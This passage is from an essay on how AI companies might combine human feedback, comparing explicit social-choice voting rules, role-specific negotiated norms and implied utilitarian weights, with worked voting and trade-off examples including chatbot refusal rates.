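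Conitzer and colleagues discuss this choice for whole populations. A country could train a system on its own citizens' feedback, or people could form groups after giving feedback and pool their resources to build their own systems. But a national government may need one system for all its citizens, and systems with different goals may conflict when they interact. Someone also has to decide which features users may personalise, and that decision affects people who never use the chatbot.

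### Choosing the rule openly

Conitzer and colleagues argue that social choice theory should guide how companies collect and combine feedback. Ordinary RLHF has an aggregation rule that nobody chose. They would make the rule explicit, and they describe several ways to do so:

- A jury ranks several answers to each question. A voting rule combines the rankings, and the company trains its reward model on the result.
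- A model predicts how each kind of person would rate an answer. The company applies a rule of its choice to the predicted ratings of a representative sample.
- The system holds a simulated vote each time someone asks a question. It could even choose several winners and present them as typical answers.

They would also have companies choose the people who give feedback more carefully, for example by using methods for selecting citizens' assemblies.

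An explicit rule is easier to criticise, but someone still has to pick it. In one of their examples, 23 people rank three options.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Each of the three options wins under a different respectable rule. The Borda count selects C. Instant runoff, the single transferable vote with one winner, selects A. Ranked pairs, which resolves a majority cycle by ignoring its narrowest victory, selects B.

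Social choice theory can still help. A company that expects many near-identical answers has a good reason to avoid the Borda count, and one that lets anyone open an account needs a rule that doesn't reward multiple accounts. But the theory can't settle the moral question of whether a chatbot should protect a small group from a large loss when that means a small loss for everyone else.

### Norms instead of preferences

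Tan and colleagues think combining preferences is the wrong goal. In their view, people often don't have a ready-made preference for a company to discover. They work one out from their reasons and values, and sometimes they can't put those values on a single scale. A preference can also be malicious or badly informed, and a utility function gives no way to tell which preferences should count.

They also object that companies confuse judgements about what meets a standard with judgements about what the labeller wants. A labeller who picks the less harmful of two answers is applying a standard, and may not want that answer for themselves. The experiment that mixed helpfulness and harmlessness labels illustrates the danger of confusing the two.

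Their alternative is to give each AI system norms suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. Pupils who compare a tutor chatbot's answers may prefer the ones that do their homework, but pupils, parents and teachers might all agree that a tutor should explain the method and let pupils do the homework themselves. Because each system would follow its own norms, nobody would need a utility function for humanity.

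This seems right for many everyday roles. We assess doctors and judges by the standards of their jobs, not by how well they satisfy everyone's combined preferences. What happens when negotiations fail is less clear. If the parties fall back on whatever the company was already doing, those who like the status quo can hold out for more, as Ben could under the Nash bargaining solution when he had little to lose. Norms can also leave out details needed to apply them. "Help the user unless it would seriously harm others" is easy to accept, but applying it requires specifying how serious and how likely a harm has to be.

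### Does every trade-off imply weights?

A utilitarian can use those gaps to argue that floors, votes and norms are implicit sums. On this view, anyone who consistently accepts some trade-offs and refuses others is giving people weights, and it would be more honest to choose those weights directly. Aouad and colleagues make a similar appeal to Harsanyi's theorem, though they note that the theorem is about lotteries, while their utilities are for definite answers.

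Harm floors support part of this argument, because the best outcome under a floor also maximises a weighted sum. More generally, when the possible outcomes form a convex set, any outcome that can't be improved for one person without hurting another maximises some weighted sum of utilities.

But those weights may change from one decision to the next. With a floor of 0, Ana's weight was 1.5. If Carl's weight on brevity were −10 instead of −4, the same floor would lead to the same chatbot, but Ana's implied weight would be 4.5. A designer who had fixed her weight at 1.5 would then let her fall to −1. The designer chose the floor, and we can work out the weights only afterwards.

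The utilitarian can answer that a floor isn't consistent in the sense Harsanyi's theorem requires. Suppose plan A leaves Ana at −1 with a total of 10, and plan B leaves her at 0 with a total of 1. Under a floor of 0, B is better. Now replace each plan with a coin toss between it and plan C, which gives Ana 1 and also has a total of 1. The toss with A gives Ana an expected welfare of 0 and an expected total of 5.5. The toss with B gives her 0.5 and a total of 1. Both tosses meet the floor, so the one with A is better. Mixing both plans with the same third plan has reversed their ranking, which violates one of the expected-utility axioms. Diamond's coin toss violates it too, and anyone who thinks chances matter for fairness can reject the axiom here for the same reason.

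Someone can also be consistent without having exact weights. Suppose the council can't say whether quiet matters more for Ana's street or Carl's garden, and still can't when a bench is added to the garden. If the two had been exactly equal, the bench would have made the council favour the garden. Tan and colleagues suggest representing such judgements with ranges or several values, much like Pivato's sets of weights. The council may still have to choose, but we can't infer a precise rate of exchange between Ana and Carl from a single choice.

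So not every trade-off implies weights, but working out the implied weights is still a useful check on norms. Suppose a chatbot's rules would have it refuse another 1,000 harmless questions about medicines to prevent one more poisoning, but no more than 10 about household chemicals. If the company had it refuse 1,000 fewer harmless questions about medicines and 1,000 more about chemicals, it would allow one more poisoning and might prevent dozens. Unless someone can explain why the two cases should be different, the rules allow more poisonings than necessary without making the chatbot any more helpful.
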